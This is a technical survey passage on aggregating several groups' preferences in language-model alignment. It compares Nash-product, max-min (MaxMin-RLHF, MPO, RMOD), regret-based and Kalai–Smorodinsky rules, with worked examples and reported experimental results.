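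The same bound holds for the average and for the worst-off party's score, so the amount of data needed is no reason to prefer one of these rules. The bound assumes, among other things, linear rewards, the added constant C₀ and policies that never mix responses to a prompt. If P, Q and R were the possible responses to the only prompt, such a policy would have to choose R. With many similar prompts, it could give P on half of them and Q on the rest, because Zhong and colleagues average over prompts before multiplying.

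In a simulation with 24 parties in three clusters, their method came closer to the best Nash product than estimating each party's reward independently did, at every sample size from 150 to 3,000 comparisons. Fitting one reward model to everyone's choices fell far short of the best product, and more data did not close the gap.

### Repeating a weighted sum

The gradient of a log-sum is the gradient of a weighted sum whose weights keep changing during training, so a model can be trained on a product by training it on that weighted sum. *Projection Optimization* (Xiong and Singh, 2025) uses a similar idea in a method that needs almost no further training and covers the whole family of power means, including the product.

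The method starts from a target, such as a Nash product of at least 24. The pairs of scores that meet the target form a convex set. In each round, the method finds the point in this set nearest to the average scores so far and uses the direction from those scores to that point as the weights for the next weighted sum. For a product, each weight is proportional to 1 over the matching coordinate of that point. These are the same implicit weights as before, calculated at the target instead of at the current policy.

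In the three-policy example, equal weights pick X, with gains of 10 and 1. The nearest point with a product of 24 is about (10.3, 2.3), which is mostly in B's direction from X. The ratio λ of B's weight to A's is therefore about 4.4, and the weighted sum picks Z. The average of X and Z is (6, 3.5). The nearest target point to this average gives a λ of about 1.6, so the weighted sum picks Y. It picks Y again in the next round, and the running average moves towards Y.

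The target in this example is the highest product available. If a developer sets the target any higher, no policy reaches it and the method minimizes a distance instead. Distances depend on units, so rescaling the rewards separately can then change the result. Xiong and Singh also subtract the KL penalty from each group's score before combining the scores. Multiplying B's reward by 10 while β stays the same then does not multiply B's penalized score by 10, which breaks scale invariance.

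The advantage of weighted sums is that they need no more training once a developer has trained one policy for each reward, with the same reference policy and the same β. Multiplying the policies' probabilities for a response, each raised to the power of its reward's weight, gives the best policy for the weighted sum. Xiong and Singh used this method with Llama2-7B and reward models for harmlessness, helpfulness and humour. They ran seven rounds and estimated the scores from 100 samples.

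Xiong and Singh's main experiments used the power mean with p = 0.5, halfway between the average and the Nash product. For harmlessness and helpfulness with equal weights, the final distance to the target was 0.015, compared with 0.103 for the same shortcut with fixed weights. For harmlessness and humour the difference was much smaller, 0.720 against 0.723. Response-level training on the combined reward was the worst method in nine of the ten settings. It replaced negative scores with 0, which they suspect left the model with no gradient to follow, so its poor results may be due more to badly placed baselines than to response-level combination itself. They also measured success by the distance that their own method minimizes.

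### GTAlign's product of two welfares

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *GTAlign*, had more success rewarding each response with a product-based score, √(U · L), where U is a score for the user's welfare and L a score for the "welfare" of the model and its provider. Half of U is the quality of the answer, and the rest depends on how short the response and the reasoning are. L is 40% answer quality, 20% length and 40% a score for the model's reasoning, in which it has to write out a table of payoffs for the user and itself and find the action that is best for both.

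All these components have known, bounded scales, so the product avoids most of the difficulties with negative gains. Zhu and colleagues chose it for other reasons. It makes the reward 0 if either party gets nothing, and it gives more weight to improving the worse-off party's outcome.

They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small open model, on mathematics, writing, ambiguous questions and harmful requests, and compared the product with an equal-weight sum of U and L. The next table gives the results on test questions.

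| Task | Answer quality, product | Answer quality, sum | User welfare, product | User welfare, sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.498 | 0.419 | 0.417 | 0.292 |
| Writing | 0.762 | 0.725 | 0.465 | 0.397 |
| Ambiguous questions | 0.923 | 0.910 | 0.656 | 0.618 |
| Harmful requests | 0.980 | 0.609 | 0.622 | 0.620 |

The model's own welfare was slightly lower in mathematics and writing when it was trained on the product. The model trained on the product gave the better response for both parties on 106 of 337 mathematics questions, and the model trained on the sum did so on 35. On the rest, each model's response was better for one party. The model trained on the product also did better on average on three datasets outside the training data. Three human raters gave its responses 4.15 out of 5 on average, against 3.73 for a model trained only to imitate good examples, but they did not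 rate the model trained on the sum.

The large gap on harmful requests needs some caution, because the sum did worse there than either of its parts. A model trained on L alone scored 0.947 and one trained on U alone scored 0.725. Variation between training runs may explain some of that result. The experiment also does not test scale invariance, because nobody rescaled U or L. Zhu and colleagues made most of the decisions about relative importance when they set the weights within the two scores by hand.

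### Bargaining over each update

The policy-level methods described so far need a baseline score for each group. Navon, Shamsian and colleagues (2022), in *Multi-Task Learning as a Bargaining Game*, avoid this by applying Nash's rule to each model update instead of to the finished policy. They developed their method, Nash-MTL, for networks that learn several tasks at once, and other researchers have since tried it on language models. The paper uses losses, but the method can be stated the same way for rewards.

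Let v_i be the gradient of group i's average score at the current parameters, and let Δ be a small change to them. To a first approximation, Δ raises group i's score by v_i · Δ, the inner product of the two vectors. Nash-MTL treats this improvement as group i's utility. The groups choose among all changes up to some maximum length, and if they fail to agree the model stays as it is, which gives each of them 0. The Nash solution is the change that maximizes

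log(v_1 · Δ) + log(v_2 · Δ) + … + log(v_n · Δ).

A longer step in a good direction helps everyone, so the best change has the maximum length. At that point the gradient of the log-sum must point the same way as Δ itself, or turning Δ slightly would raise the total. The gradient is the sum of the vectors v_i, each divided by v_i · Δ. Apart from its length, the update is therefore

Δ = α_1 v_1 + α_2 v_2 + … + α_n v_n, with α_i = 1/(v_i · Δ).

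Each group's weight is again 1 over its gain, now measured over a single step. Navon and colleagues write this condition as GᵀGα = 1/α, where the columns of G are the gradients, α is the vector of weights, and 1/α is the vector of their reciprocals. They approximate the solution by solving a series of easier convex problems.

If the gradients are perpendicular, no group's update affects another's score, and α_i is 1 divided by the length of v_i. Gradients of length 3 and 0.5 get weights of 1/3 and 2, so each contributes a step of length 1. Multiplying B's scores by 10 makes its gradient ten times as long and its weight a tenth as large. When the gradients are not perpendicular, a group gets more weight if the others' updates hurt it and less if they help it. With two groups, both weights change by the same factor, so the solution still scales both gradients to the same length and adds them.

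Adding a constant to a group's scores does not change its gradient, so the arbitrary zero of a Bradley–Terry score has no effect. The log-sum's problem with zero gains at the start of training also disappears, because a useful update gives every group a positive improvement. The KL penalty has to stay outside the bargain because the divergence is already at its minimum at the reference policy. If the penalty were one of the parties, no update could reduce it, and the bargaining could not start.

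Without a baseline, the result depends on where training starts. Navon and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, their method approaches a Pareto-stationary point, from which no small change improves every group's score to a first approximation. There are usually many such points. In a two-task illustration with five starting points, the method ended at different trade-offs. In the three-policy example, a model that begins at X stays there because any move towards Y lowers A's score, even though Y's product of gains is more than twice X's. The starting model thus acts as a fallback that improves for everyone with each step, and a group that the reference policy already serves well can keep its advantage.

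Navon and colleagues tested the method on predicting 11 properties of molecules. Errors were on average 62% higher than with a separate network for each property, compared with 178% higher for a network trained on the plain sum of the losses. Minimizing the sum of the logarithms of the losses, which is also scale-invariant, gave errors 78% higher. This objective resembles the log-sum of gains, but it weights each task by 1 divided by its loss, so tasks that are already going well get the most weight rather than the least.

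On the MT10 benchmark, in which a simulated robot arm learns ten tasks, Nash-MTL succeeded 91% of the time, compared with 49% for a standard shared model. Computing a separate gradient for every task raised the time per episode from 7.3 to 40.7 seconds. Recalculating the weights once every 100 steps cut this to 7.9 seconds, with a success rate of 87%.

### Changes of scale that are not linear

Two reward models can differ in more than their unit and zero. One may stretch the differences among good responses and compress those among bad ones, while ranking all responses the same way as the other. *Monotonic Transformation Invariant Multi-task Learning* (Murthy, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) proposes DiBS-MTL, a method that is unaffected by such differences too. At each update, its simplest version scales every task's gradient to length 1 and adds the scaled gradients.

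Replacing a group's average score s with h(s), where h is any smooth function with a positive slope, multiplies the gradient by that slope. This changes the gradient's length but not its direction, so the update stays the same. With two groups, or with perpendicular gradients, the simple version moves in the same direction as Nash-MTL.

Nash-MTL should also have this invariance when its update is solved exactly, although Murthy and colleagues say it lacks it. The equation for a single update cancels any positive factor on a gradient, including one that changes from step to step. Nash's solution for a whole problem does lack the invariance, since it is unaffected only by changes of unit and zero. Nash-MTL's failures in their experiments probably occur because the method only approximates its weights, and the approximation may break down when gradients differ enormously in size.

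Those failures were severe. Murthy and colleagues changed the reward for one of the ten robot tasks, for example by raising it to the fourth power while keeping its sign. The next table gives the share of tasks each method completed.

| Method | Original rewards | "Reach" changed | "Window open" changed | "Peg insert" changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiBS-MTL, simple version | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.70 |
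| Nash-MTL | 0.97 | Training failed | Training failed | Training failed |
| Plain sum | 0.85 | 0.48 | 0.20 | 0.23 |

The transformation also affected DiBS-MTL, whose guarantee does not quite cover this test. The researchers transformed the reward at each step rather than the average reward, and this can change which policy has the higher average. The same limit applies to language models. A function applied to a group's average score does not affect DiBS-MTL, but applying one to the score of each response, as the log-sigmoid rule does, can change which policy the group prefers.

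Setting all gradients to the same length also loses Nash-MTL's protection against lowering a group's score. Suppose two groups want nearly the same change to the model, and a third group's gradient lies at 135 degrees to theirs. The sum of the three normalized gradients then lowers the third group's score, because the other two outweigh it. Nash-MTL's exact update raises all three scores, because the logarithm rules out any change that doesn't improve every group's score.

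## Maximizing the worst-off group's score: MaxMin-RLHF

The max-min rule selects the policy whose lowest group score is highest, so it protects the worst-off group more directly than a logarithm does. In the three-policy example, the lowest scores are 1 under X, 4 under Y and 2 under Z, so the rule selects Y. Its best-known use for language models is MaxMin-RLHF, which Chakraborty and colleagues based on the egalitarian principle in social choice theory that a society should make its worst-off members as well off as possible.

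### How badly a pooled reward model can serve a minority

Chakraborty and colleagues begin with a lower bound on the harm done by fitting one reward model to everyone's choices. With unlimited data, this model learns the average of the groups' choice frequencies, weighted by each group's share of the data. Suppose a minority supplies 10% of the data and picks one response over another 20% of the time, while the majority picks it 80% of the time. The model then learns a frequency of 74%, which is 6 points from the majority's and 54 points from the minority's.

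To turn this into a statement about rewards, they assume that a score is a linear function of a response's features. Let φ be the pooled model's parameters, φ_u the parameters that fit group u, η(u) the group's share of the data, and D the largest possible length of a feature vector. Then

‖φ − φ_u‖ ≥ ε · (1 − η(u)) / (4D).

With two groups, ε is the distance between their choice frequencies, which is 0.6 in the example. With more groups, ε is how much further u's choices are from some other group's than any third group's choices are. The bound holds because a small change in the parameters changes the predicted frequencies only slightly, so a large gap in frequencies requires a large gap in parameters.

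A second bound compares the policy trained on the pooled model with group u's own best policy, scoring both by u's reward minus the KL penalty. The stated minimum loss is proportional to ε(1 − η(u)). But the proof squares the parameter gap without squaring ε(1 − η(u)), which is at most 1, so it supports at most a weaker bound with that factor squared. Both versions of the bound grow as the group becomes more distinctive and as its share of the data shrinks.

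An experiment with two simulated groups showed the same pattern. One group wanted answers a primary-school pupil could follow, and the other wanted answers only a PhD student in the field could understand. When the groups were equally large, a pooled reward model predicted 67% of one group's choices and 70% of the other's. When the majority was ten times as large as the minority, the model predicted 72% of the majority's choices and 42% of the minority's, which is worse than guessing. *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (2026) also finds, in a controlled setting with fixed groups, that averaging underserves minorities.

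### Learning the groups

Preference data often do not record which group a person belongs to. MaxMin-RLHF therefore learns the groups and their reward models together, using a form of expectation-maximization. The developer chooses the number of groups and starts with one reward model for each. The algorithm then repeats two steps:

1. Assign each person to the reward model that gives the highest probability to all of that person's recorded choices.
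2. Refit each reward model to the choices of the people assigned to it.

The spread of Bradley–Terry scores reflects how consistently people choose, so this procedure can separate careful annotators from careless ones even if both want the same things. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) objects that a related use of expectation-maximization adds complexity and lacks guarantees.

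It is sometimes impossible to identify the groups from preference data. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, consider a population in which half the people have exactly the opposite preferences to the other half. Every pair of responses then splits the population 50–50, as it would if everyone were indifferent. If each person makes only one pairwise choice, no amount of data can distinguish the divided population from the indifferent one. Asking each person to choose the best of three responses identifies the mix of preferences, under some conditions on the rewards and the variety of responses.

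### Updating on the lowest score

Given a reward model r_u for each group, MaxMin-RLHF chooses the policy π that maximizes

min_u E[r_u(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

At each step, the algorithm estimates every group's average score under the current policy and finds the lowest. It then updates the policy to increase that group's reward minus the KL penalty, using proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. In effect, the lowest-scoring group has a weight of 1 and every other group has a weight of 0. These weights switch abruptly when a different group starts to score lowest.

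The KL penalty is the same for every group, so it does not affect which group is lowest. But with the penalty, one nearly indifferent group can limit how far the policy moves from the reference policy. Suppose the scores are gains over the reference policy, and one group can gain at most 0.01. The reference policy has an objective value of 0. Any other policy's lowest gain is at most 0.01, so with β = 0.1 it can beat the reference policy only if its KL divergence is below 0.1. The other groups may gain much more from a larger change, but the objective includes only the lowest gain.

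### The GPT-2 and Tulu2-7B experiments

Chakraborty and colleagues first tested the method on GPT-2, a small language model, which they trained to write film reviews. The majority group, which supplied 80% of the preference data, wanted positive reviews, and the minority group wanted short ones. Training with one reward model fitted to both groups' data made the reviews very positive but longer than the minority wanted. MaxMin-RLHF produced reviews that were both positive and short.

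The larger experiment used Tulu2-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters. GPT-4 simulated the annotators, following instructions such as to prefer concise answers or very informative ones. Each group had 30 simulated users for training and 10 for testing, and the algorithm assigned all users to the right groups after four rounds. GPT-4 also judged the trained models on 50 prompts. The next table gives the percentage of comparisons that each model won against the original Tulu2-7B under each group's preferences.

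| Groups | MaxMin-RLHF | Pooled reward, equal groups | Pooled reward, 10:1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple / PhD-level | 57.5 / 60.0 | 56.0 / 52.0 | 55.1 / 45.1 |
| Concise / informative | 54.5 / 56.0 | 53.7 / 54.0 | 54.0 / 46.0 |
| Friendly / unfriendly | 57.8 / 55.6 | 55.9 / 52.6 | 56.0 / 45.0 |

MaxMin-RLHF has the higher figure in every comparison, but much of its lead over the last column comes from the unequal data. Its training groups were equal in size, so the middle column is the fairer comparison. There it raises the worse-off group's win rate by 5.5, 0.8 and 2.9 points. With only 50 prompts, differences this small could be due to chance.

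Later work found that the method works poorly when a group supplies little data. In *SharedRep-RLHF*, Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025) repeated the film-review experiment, and the minority had to supply about 20% of the data before its results came close to the majority's. A small group's reward model is unreliable, and the max-min rule gives that model all the weight whenever the group scores lowest.

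An alternative to MaxMin-RLHF learns a set of shared features from everyone's choices and uses each group's own data only to weight those features. In a version of the film-review task where both groups liked short reviews, a minority with 1% of the data scored 0.69 with this method, 0.59 with MaxMin-RLHF and 0.81 with a policy trained on the true rewards. On mathematics problems, the shared features helped when the minority supplied 10% of the data or less, but MaxMin-RLHF did better at 15% and 20%.

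Researchers now often use MaxMin-RLHF as a point of comparison. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) lists it among the methods that make explicit the choice of how to combine preferences, and warns that some work in this area is not yet settled practice.

### Which changes of scale the rule withstands

The rule depends only on the order of the groups' average scores, so applying the same increasing function to all of them leaves its choice unchanged, even if the function is not linear. Changing only one group's scores can alter the choice, as the next table shows.

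| Change | Lowest scores under X, Y, Z | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1, 4, 2 | Y |
| All scores cubed | 1, 64, 8 | Y |
| All scores + 10 | 11, 14, 12 | Y |
| B's scores × 10 | 10, 6, 2 | X |
| B's scores + 10 | 10, 6, 2 | X |
| B's scores ÷ 10 | 0.1, 0.4, 0.6 | Z |
| B's scores − 10 | −9, −6, −4 | Z |

Multiplying B's scores by 10 makes the rule pick X, the worst policy for B. Group A now has the lower score under every policy, so only A's scores affect the choice. Inflating a group's scores therefore hurts that group under the max-min rule, whereas it helps the group under a sum.

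The result for cubing holds only if the function applies to average scores, as with DiBS-MTL, rather than to the score of each response. It also requires no KL penalty, since cubing changes the size of the rewards relative to the penalty. With a penalty, adding the same constant to all scores is still harmless, and so is multiplying them all by the same constant if the developer multiplies β by it too.

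The max-min rule has one advantage over the unweighted product. Splitting B into three identical subgroups does not change any policy's lowest score, so it cannot change which policy is chosen. But because only the lowest score matters, the rule also gives a group of ten people the same protection as a group of a million.

### Whether Bradley–Terry fitting makes the scores comparable

MaxMin-RLHF does not put the groups' scores on a common scale. It compares the outputs of separately fitted Bradley–Terry models, but fitting does not determine the zero point of each group's scores. The result can therefore depend on incidental features of training, such as a reward model's starting parameters. A weighted sum does not have this problem, because adding a constant to a group's scores does not change which policy maximizes the sum.

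Kaufmann and colleagues describe a similar problem within a single reward model. If annotators compare responses within each of two subjects but never across them, the data provide no basis for comparing scores between subjects. The same is true of scores from two groups' reward models, because no recorded choice compares one group's satisfaction with the other's.

This problem is easy to miss, as a lemma from Mukherjee and colleagues shows. The lemma identifies the lowest-scoring group as the one whose own best policy, under a KL penalty, spreads its probability most widely. It cannot hold for scores with arbitrary zero points, because adding 100 to all of a group's scores can move the group from the lowest score to the highest without changing its best policy.

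Subtracting the reference policy's average score from each group's scores would fix the zero points. Each group's gains would then be measured in units of the noise in its choices, so two groups with equal gains from a single response are equally likely to prefer it to the reference response. This unit may be acceptable if the aim is to make each group about equally likely to notice an improvement. It is less suitable if the aim is to benefit each group equally, because inconsistent annotators produce small gains and can make their group look worst off. In a sum, small gains instead reduce a group's influence.

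In the GPT-2 experiment, even the unit of the reward scores was poorly determined. The preferences came from a sentiment classifier and the length of the text, so no two choices conflicted. The spread of the fitted scores may therefore have depended on when training stopped.

### The least favourable weights

The max-min rule can also be written as a weighted sum. Let s_u(π) be group u's average score, and let the weights w_u be non-negative and add up to 1. A weighted average of the groups' scores cannot be lower than the lowest score, and it equals the lowest score when that group has all the weight. So

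min_u s_u(π) = min_w Σ_u w_u · s_u(π).

MaxMin-RLHF can therefore be seen as a game in which the developer chooses a policy to raise the weighted sum, while an opponent chooses weights to lower it. The weighted sum is linear in the weights. With the KL penalty subtracted, it is concave in the policy, and mixtures of policies are available. Under these conditions, a minimax theorem says that the order of the two choices does not affect the result:

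max_π min_w [Σ_u w_u · s_u(π) − β · KL] = min_w max_π [Σ_u w_u · s_u(π) − β · KL].

The inner problem on the right-hand side is ordinary training on a weighted sum. The least favourable weights solve the outer problem, because they make the best achievable total as low as possible.

The three-policy example shows how this works without a penalty. The best weighted total is 10 if A has all the weight, 6 if B has all of it, and 5.5 if the weights are equal. It is lowest, at 4.67, when A's weight is 1/3 and B's is 2/3. Y and Z then tie, as do all mixtures of the two. Using Y two-thirds of the time and Z one-third gives both groups 4.67, while the worst-off group gets only 4 under Y alone. The weights do not single out this mixture, but with a KL penalty the best policy for any given weights is unique. If mixtures were not allowed, the worst-off group's score could be at most 4, and the two sides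 of the equation would differ.

If λ is B's weight divided by A's, the least favourable weights give λ = 2. After B's scores grow tenfold, λ falls to 2/15 or less. A λ of 1/5 would cancel the change, so the max-min rule overcorrects. The product's implicit weights cancel the change exactly.

### MPO: finding the weights after training

Wang, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *MPO*, use the minimax result to avoid further reinforcement learning. They start with one policy for each objective, all trained with the same reference policy and the same β, and combine the policies' probabilities in the same way as Xiong and Singh. Only the weights remain to be found. MPO chooses the ones that minimize the average over prompts of

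log Σ_y π_1(y | x)^w_1 · π_2(y | x)^w_2 · … · π_n(y | x)^w_n.

The sum over responses is 1 when one policy has all the weight, and lower when policies that share the weight disagree. To find the minimum, the algorithm samples responses from the reference policy, estimates how each weight affects the expression, and adjusts the weights in small steps.

Wang, Gui and colleagues note that max-min needs comparable rewards, because a reward that is lower than all the others for every response will largely determine the policy. They therefore subtract β · log E[e^(r/β)] from each reward r, where the average is over the reference policy's responses to the prompt. This removes any constant added to a reward, even one that varies by prompt. It doesn't remove differences in units, although they describe the result as a shared scale. Doubling one reward at the same β makes that objective's own policy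 more extreme, which can change the final mixture.

After this subtraction, a reward equals β times the logarithm of π_k(y | x)/π_ref(y | x), where π_k is the policy trained for objective k. Substituting this into the penalized objective cancels the reference policy and leaves −β · KL(π ‖ π_k). MPO therefore finds the policy with the smallest maximum KL divergence from the single-objective policies.

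In a film-review test with LLaMA 3.2-3B, MPO gave positive sentiment a weight of 0.386 and gave the rest to brevity. These weights did better on MPO's own objective than six fixed alternatives. A larger test trained Qwen 2.5-7B to be helpful, harmless and humorous. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 judged each policy's responses against the reference model's. The next table shows each policy's lowest win rate across the three objectives, in percent.

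| Policy | β = 0.1 | β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Trained for helpfulness only | 39.1 | 47.6 |
| Equal combination of the three policies | 44.8 | 50.0 |
| MaxMin-RLHF | 44.6 | 46.1 |
| MPO | 46.3 | 53.1 |

MPO did best at both settings, although at β = 0.1 it lost to the reference model on helpfulness. It led equal weights by 1.5 and 3.1 points. The comparison with MaxMin-RLHF is harder to interpret, because that method used separate open-source reward models, while MPO combined policies trained directly on preference data. Wang, Gui and colleagues also standardized the rewards for MaxMin-RLHF, which the original method does not do.

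At β = 0.1, the weight on humour fell to almost zero. The policy trained for harmlessness already scored well on humour, so humour did not limit the lowest score. MPO avoids another round of reinforcement learning, but it has to keep all the single-objective policies in memory and recalculate the weights whenever a developer adds an objective.

### RMOD: finding the weights during decoding

Son, Bankes and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models*, apply the same idea while the model is writing. Their method, RMOD, leaves the reference model unchanged and trains a value function for each objective, which predicts the final reward from an unfinished response. In the main experiments it builds the response in blocks of 16 tokens, which are words or parts of words, as follows:

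1. The reference model proposes 16 possible next blocks.
2. The value functions predict how each block would affect each objective.
3. The algorithm starts from equal weights and moves them towards the least favourable ones for these candidates.
4. It adds the block with the highest weighted value to the response.

The weights can therefore change within a response. If the text so far is helpful but risky, harmlessness can get more weight in the next block.

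Son and colleagues tested RMOD with gemma-2-2b-it on prompts about helpfulness and harmlessness. With GPT-4o as the judge, its win rate against the reference model on the worse of the two objectives was 59.1%, compared with 57.6% for the same procedure with equal weights. A model trained to imitate RMOD's responses reached 57.9%. RMOD took 3.28 seconds per 100 tokens, compared with 3.14 for equal weights and 0.32 for the imitating model. In another test with up to ten values, such as autonomy and compassion, the lowest reward was consistently higher with RMOD than with equal weights, but both methods did worse as the number of values grew.

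RMOD does not align the units or zero points of the reward models. The helpfulness and harmlessness scores came from two separate models, so adding a constant to one model's scores could change which objective RMOD targeted. It could also change the evaluation results, because Son and colleagues compared pairs of responses by each response's lowest reward, alongside GPT-4o's judgements.

They also report that strengthening the rewards relative to the KL penalty shifts the weights from nearly equal towards the worst objective. The nearly equal weights probably come from the algorithm rather than from the max-min rule. A very strong penalty keeps the policy close to the reference policy, so the exact solution gives all the weight to whichever objective scores lowest under the reference policy. RMOD starts from equal weights and takes smaller steps when the rewards are weaker, so it may stop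 before reaching that solution.

### Ties, slow progress and soft minimums

When two groups tie for the lowest score, an update that helps one may hurt the other. Suppose training in the example has reached the best mixture of Y and Z, where both groups score 4.67. Moving towards Y raises A's score and lowers B's, so the next update has to help B, and the policy swings back and forth. A's score changes twice as fast as B's along this path, so an ordinary gradient step for A moves the policy twice as far as one for B. To stay near the best mixture, training must update on B about twice as often as on A, which matches the least favourable weights of 1/3 for A and 2/3 for B.

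Progress can be slow because each update uses only one group's reward. An update may undo earlier improvements for other groups, and the algorithm will not respond until one of them has the lowest score. Errors in the estimated averages can also make it pick the wrong group. Mukherjee and colleagues derive a sufficient number of samples that grows as 1/Δ⁴, where Δ measures how close other groups are to being the worst off, but their definition of Δ relies on the lemma about spread-out policies. Near ties should also matter less than this bound suggests, because if every estimated average is accurate to within 0.1, so is the estimated lowest score.

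The max-min rule also scores gains of 4 and 4 the same as gains of 4 and 100, even though the second pair is an improvement. A stricter version, called leximin, breaks such ties by comparing the second-lowest gains, then the third-lowest, and so on.

A soft minimum makes the updates smoother by giving every group some weight. One way to get one is to apply the log-sum-exp rule with a negative α to the groups' average scores. At Y, where A scores 6 and B scores 4, α = −1 gives A a weight of 0.12 and B 0.88. However, these weights change even when all the scores are multiplied by the same factor. A power mean with a large negative exponent avoids this, but it requires positive gains.

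Another option is to keep the max-min objective but adjust the group weights gradually. In *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024) multiply each group's weight by an exponential function of its loss, then rescale the weights to add up to 1. A group that keeps doing badly gains weight over time, while the others continue to contribute. They acknowledge that the max-min objective may still be too conservative and reduce average performance, so they also explore a compromise between the worst case and the average.

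### Comparing losses or regrets

Ramesh and colleagues build on direct preference optimization (DPO) instead of using separate reward models. DPO trains a policy on pairwise choices by treating β · log(π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)) as the score of a response. Each group's loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability that these scores give to the group's choices, so it is higher when the scores predict those choices poorly. Training lowers the largest loss. Because every group's loss is in the same unit, the method avoids the arbitrary zero points and units of separately fitted scores.

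A policy can serve groups unequally even when their losses are equal. If a group's members pick the same response 90% of the time on every pair, even perfect predictions leave a loss of about 0.33. If they agree only 60% of the time, the lowest possible loss is about 0.67. The second group can therefore have the largest loss even when there is nothing left to learn about it. The method also adds information about the group to each prompt, so the model can give different groups different answers instead of finding one compromise.

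Chidambaram and colleagues compare regrets instead. A group's regret is its average score under its own best policy minus its average score under the shared policy. They first train a policy for each group, then train the shared policy with a KL penalty to keep the largest regret small, repeatedly giving more weight to data from groups with larger regrets. As with gains over a reference policy, any constant added to a group's scores cancels in the subtraction.

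The units do not cancel when the rule minimizes the largest regret. In the example, A's best score is 10 and B's is 6, so the largest regrets are 5 under X, 4 under Y and 8 under Z, and the rule picks Y. If B's scores grow tenfold, the largest regrets become 50, 20 and 8, and the rule picks Z. Inflated scores help a group under this rule, as they do under a sum. The same can happen with MPO, because β times the KL divergence from a group's own policy is that group's regret with the penalty included. Dividing each group's regret by the most it could gain over a baseline would also cancel the units, which in effect gives the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule.

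## Rules that rescale each reward from the data

The Nash product is scale-invariant without a unit for any reward model. Other rules achieve this by estimating a unit for each model from its own scores. If a model's scores grow tenfold, its unit does too, so the scores divided by the unit stay the same. The unit can be the largest gain a group could get, or the spread of its scores over a batch of responses. A rule can also discard the scores and keep only each group's ranking of the options. These alternatives all depend on which options the developer compares, so an option that the rule never picks can still change its choice.

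### Equal fractions of the best possible gain

Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky published an alternative to Nash's solution in 1975. Their rule divides each group's gain by g_i^max, the largest gain that any available policy would give that group. It picks the policy that makes these fractions equal and as large as possible:

g_1(π)/g_1^max = g_2(π)/g_2^max = … = g_n(π)/g_n^max.

When the list of policies is short, there may be no policy that makes the fractions equal. In *The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution for many-objective Bayesian optimization*, Binois, Picheny and colleagues (2019) handle such cases with an extension that picks the policy whose lowest fraction is highest.

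In the three-policy example, the largest gains are 10 for A and 6 for B. As fractions of these gains, A and B get 1 and 0.17 under X, 0.60 and 0.67 under Y, and 0.20 and 1 under Z. Y has the highest minimum fraction, so the rule picks Y. If mixtures are allowed, the rule uses X about 7% of the time and Y the rest, which gives each group 63% of its largest gain.

This is the max-min rule applied to rescaled gains, so it also has least favourable weights. In the original units, these weights give λ = 4/3, the value at which X and Y tie. If B's scores grow tenfold, λ falls to 2/15, which exactly cancels the change of unit, whereas the ordinary max-min rule overcorrects.

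The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule replaces Nash's independence of irrelevant alternatives with individual monotonicity. For two groups, *Maximin Relative Improvement* (Han, Banerjee and Sun, 2026) states that a group must not end up worse off when more options become available while the baseline and the other group's best possible result stay the same. With two groups, the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule is the only one that satisfies this condition together with efficiency, symmetry and invariance to changes of unit and zero.

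The product can violate individual monotonicity. If the developer improves X so that it gives B 3 points instead of 1, the product of gains for X rises to 30 and X replaces Y as the choice. B's gain then falls from 4 to 3, although the only change was an improvement for B. If mixtures are allowed, the same improvement lowers B's gain from 4 to about 3.4 under the product but raises it from about 3.8 to 4.2 under the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule.

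Han and colleagues applied the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule to models that predict income for several groups at once. Their baseline predicted the same income for everyone. In North Dakota, predicting income from age improves on this baseline about ten times as much for non-white workers as for white workers. Minimizing the largest regret gave non-white workers 82% of their best possible improvement and white workers −74%, so predictions for white workers were worse than the baseline. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule gave both groups 57%.

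The rule is designed to produce equal percentages, so the result does not establish that the rule is fairer. It does show how much two max-min rules can differ when groups have different amounts to gain. Groups often differed in this way in the data. In 26% of 400 combinations of state, grouping and feature, one group's possible improvement was more than twice the other's.

### The cost of finding each group's best

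The largest gains are easy to find when there are only a few possible actions. *Beyond Predictions* (2025) applies the rule to decisions such as whether to approve a loan in full, in part or not at all. It uses the expected reward of each action for the bank, the applicant and the regulator, so each party's best result is its highest expected reward across the actions.

For a language model, the developer has to train a separate policy for each group, as MPO and the regret method of Chidambaram and colleagues also require. These runs need a common limit on the KL divergence from the reference policy rather than a common β, because doubling one group's scores at the same β produces a more extreme policy and more than doubles that group's best gain. A policy trained on one reward model may also exploit that model's flaws, which would inflate the group's best gain and make every shared policy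 look worse for the group than it is.

Estimation errors matter most for groups with little to gain. Han and colleagues prove that, under standard conditions, estimating from n examples per group reduces the lowest fraction by an amount at most proportional to 1/(Δ√n), where Δ is the maximum possible improvement over the baseline for the group with the least to gain. If one group is nearly indifferent and Δ falls to a tenth of its value, the same guarantee requires 100 times as many examples per group.

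The result depends on the baseline, as it does for the product. According to Binois and colleagues, a standard baseline is each group's lowest score among the options that no other option beats for everyone. In the example, this gives baselines of 2 for A and 1 for B, and the rule still picks Y.

*Balancing Fairness and Efficiency in an Optimization Model* (2020) objects that, under the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, one person who is hard to help can hold down everyone else's gains. In the paper's extreme case, one person can gain only if nobody else does, so the rule leaves everyone at the baseline. The objection is weaker when policies can be mixed at random. If no group's favourite policy leaves another group below its baseline, picking each of the n groups' favourites with probability 1/n gives every group at least 1/n of its largest possible gain. The rule must therefore guarantee every group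 at least that fraction. Maximizing the product of gains gives the same guarantee, which is weak when there are many groups.

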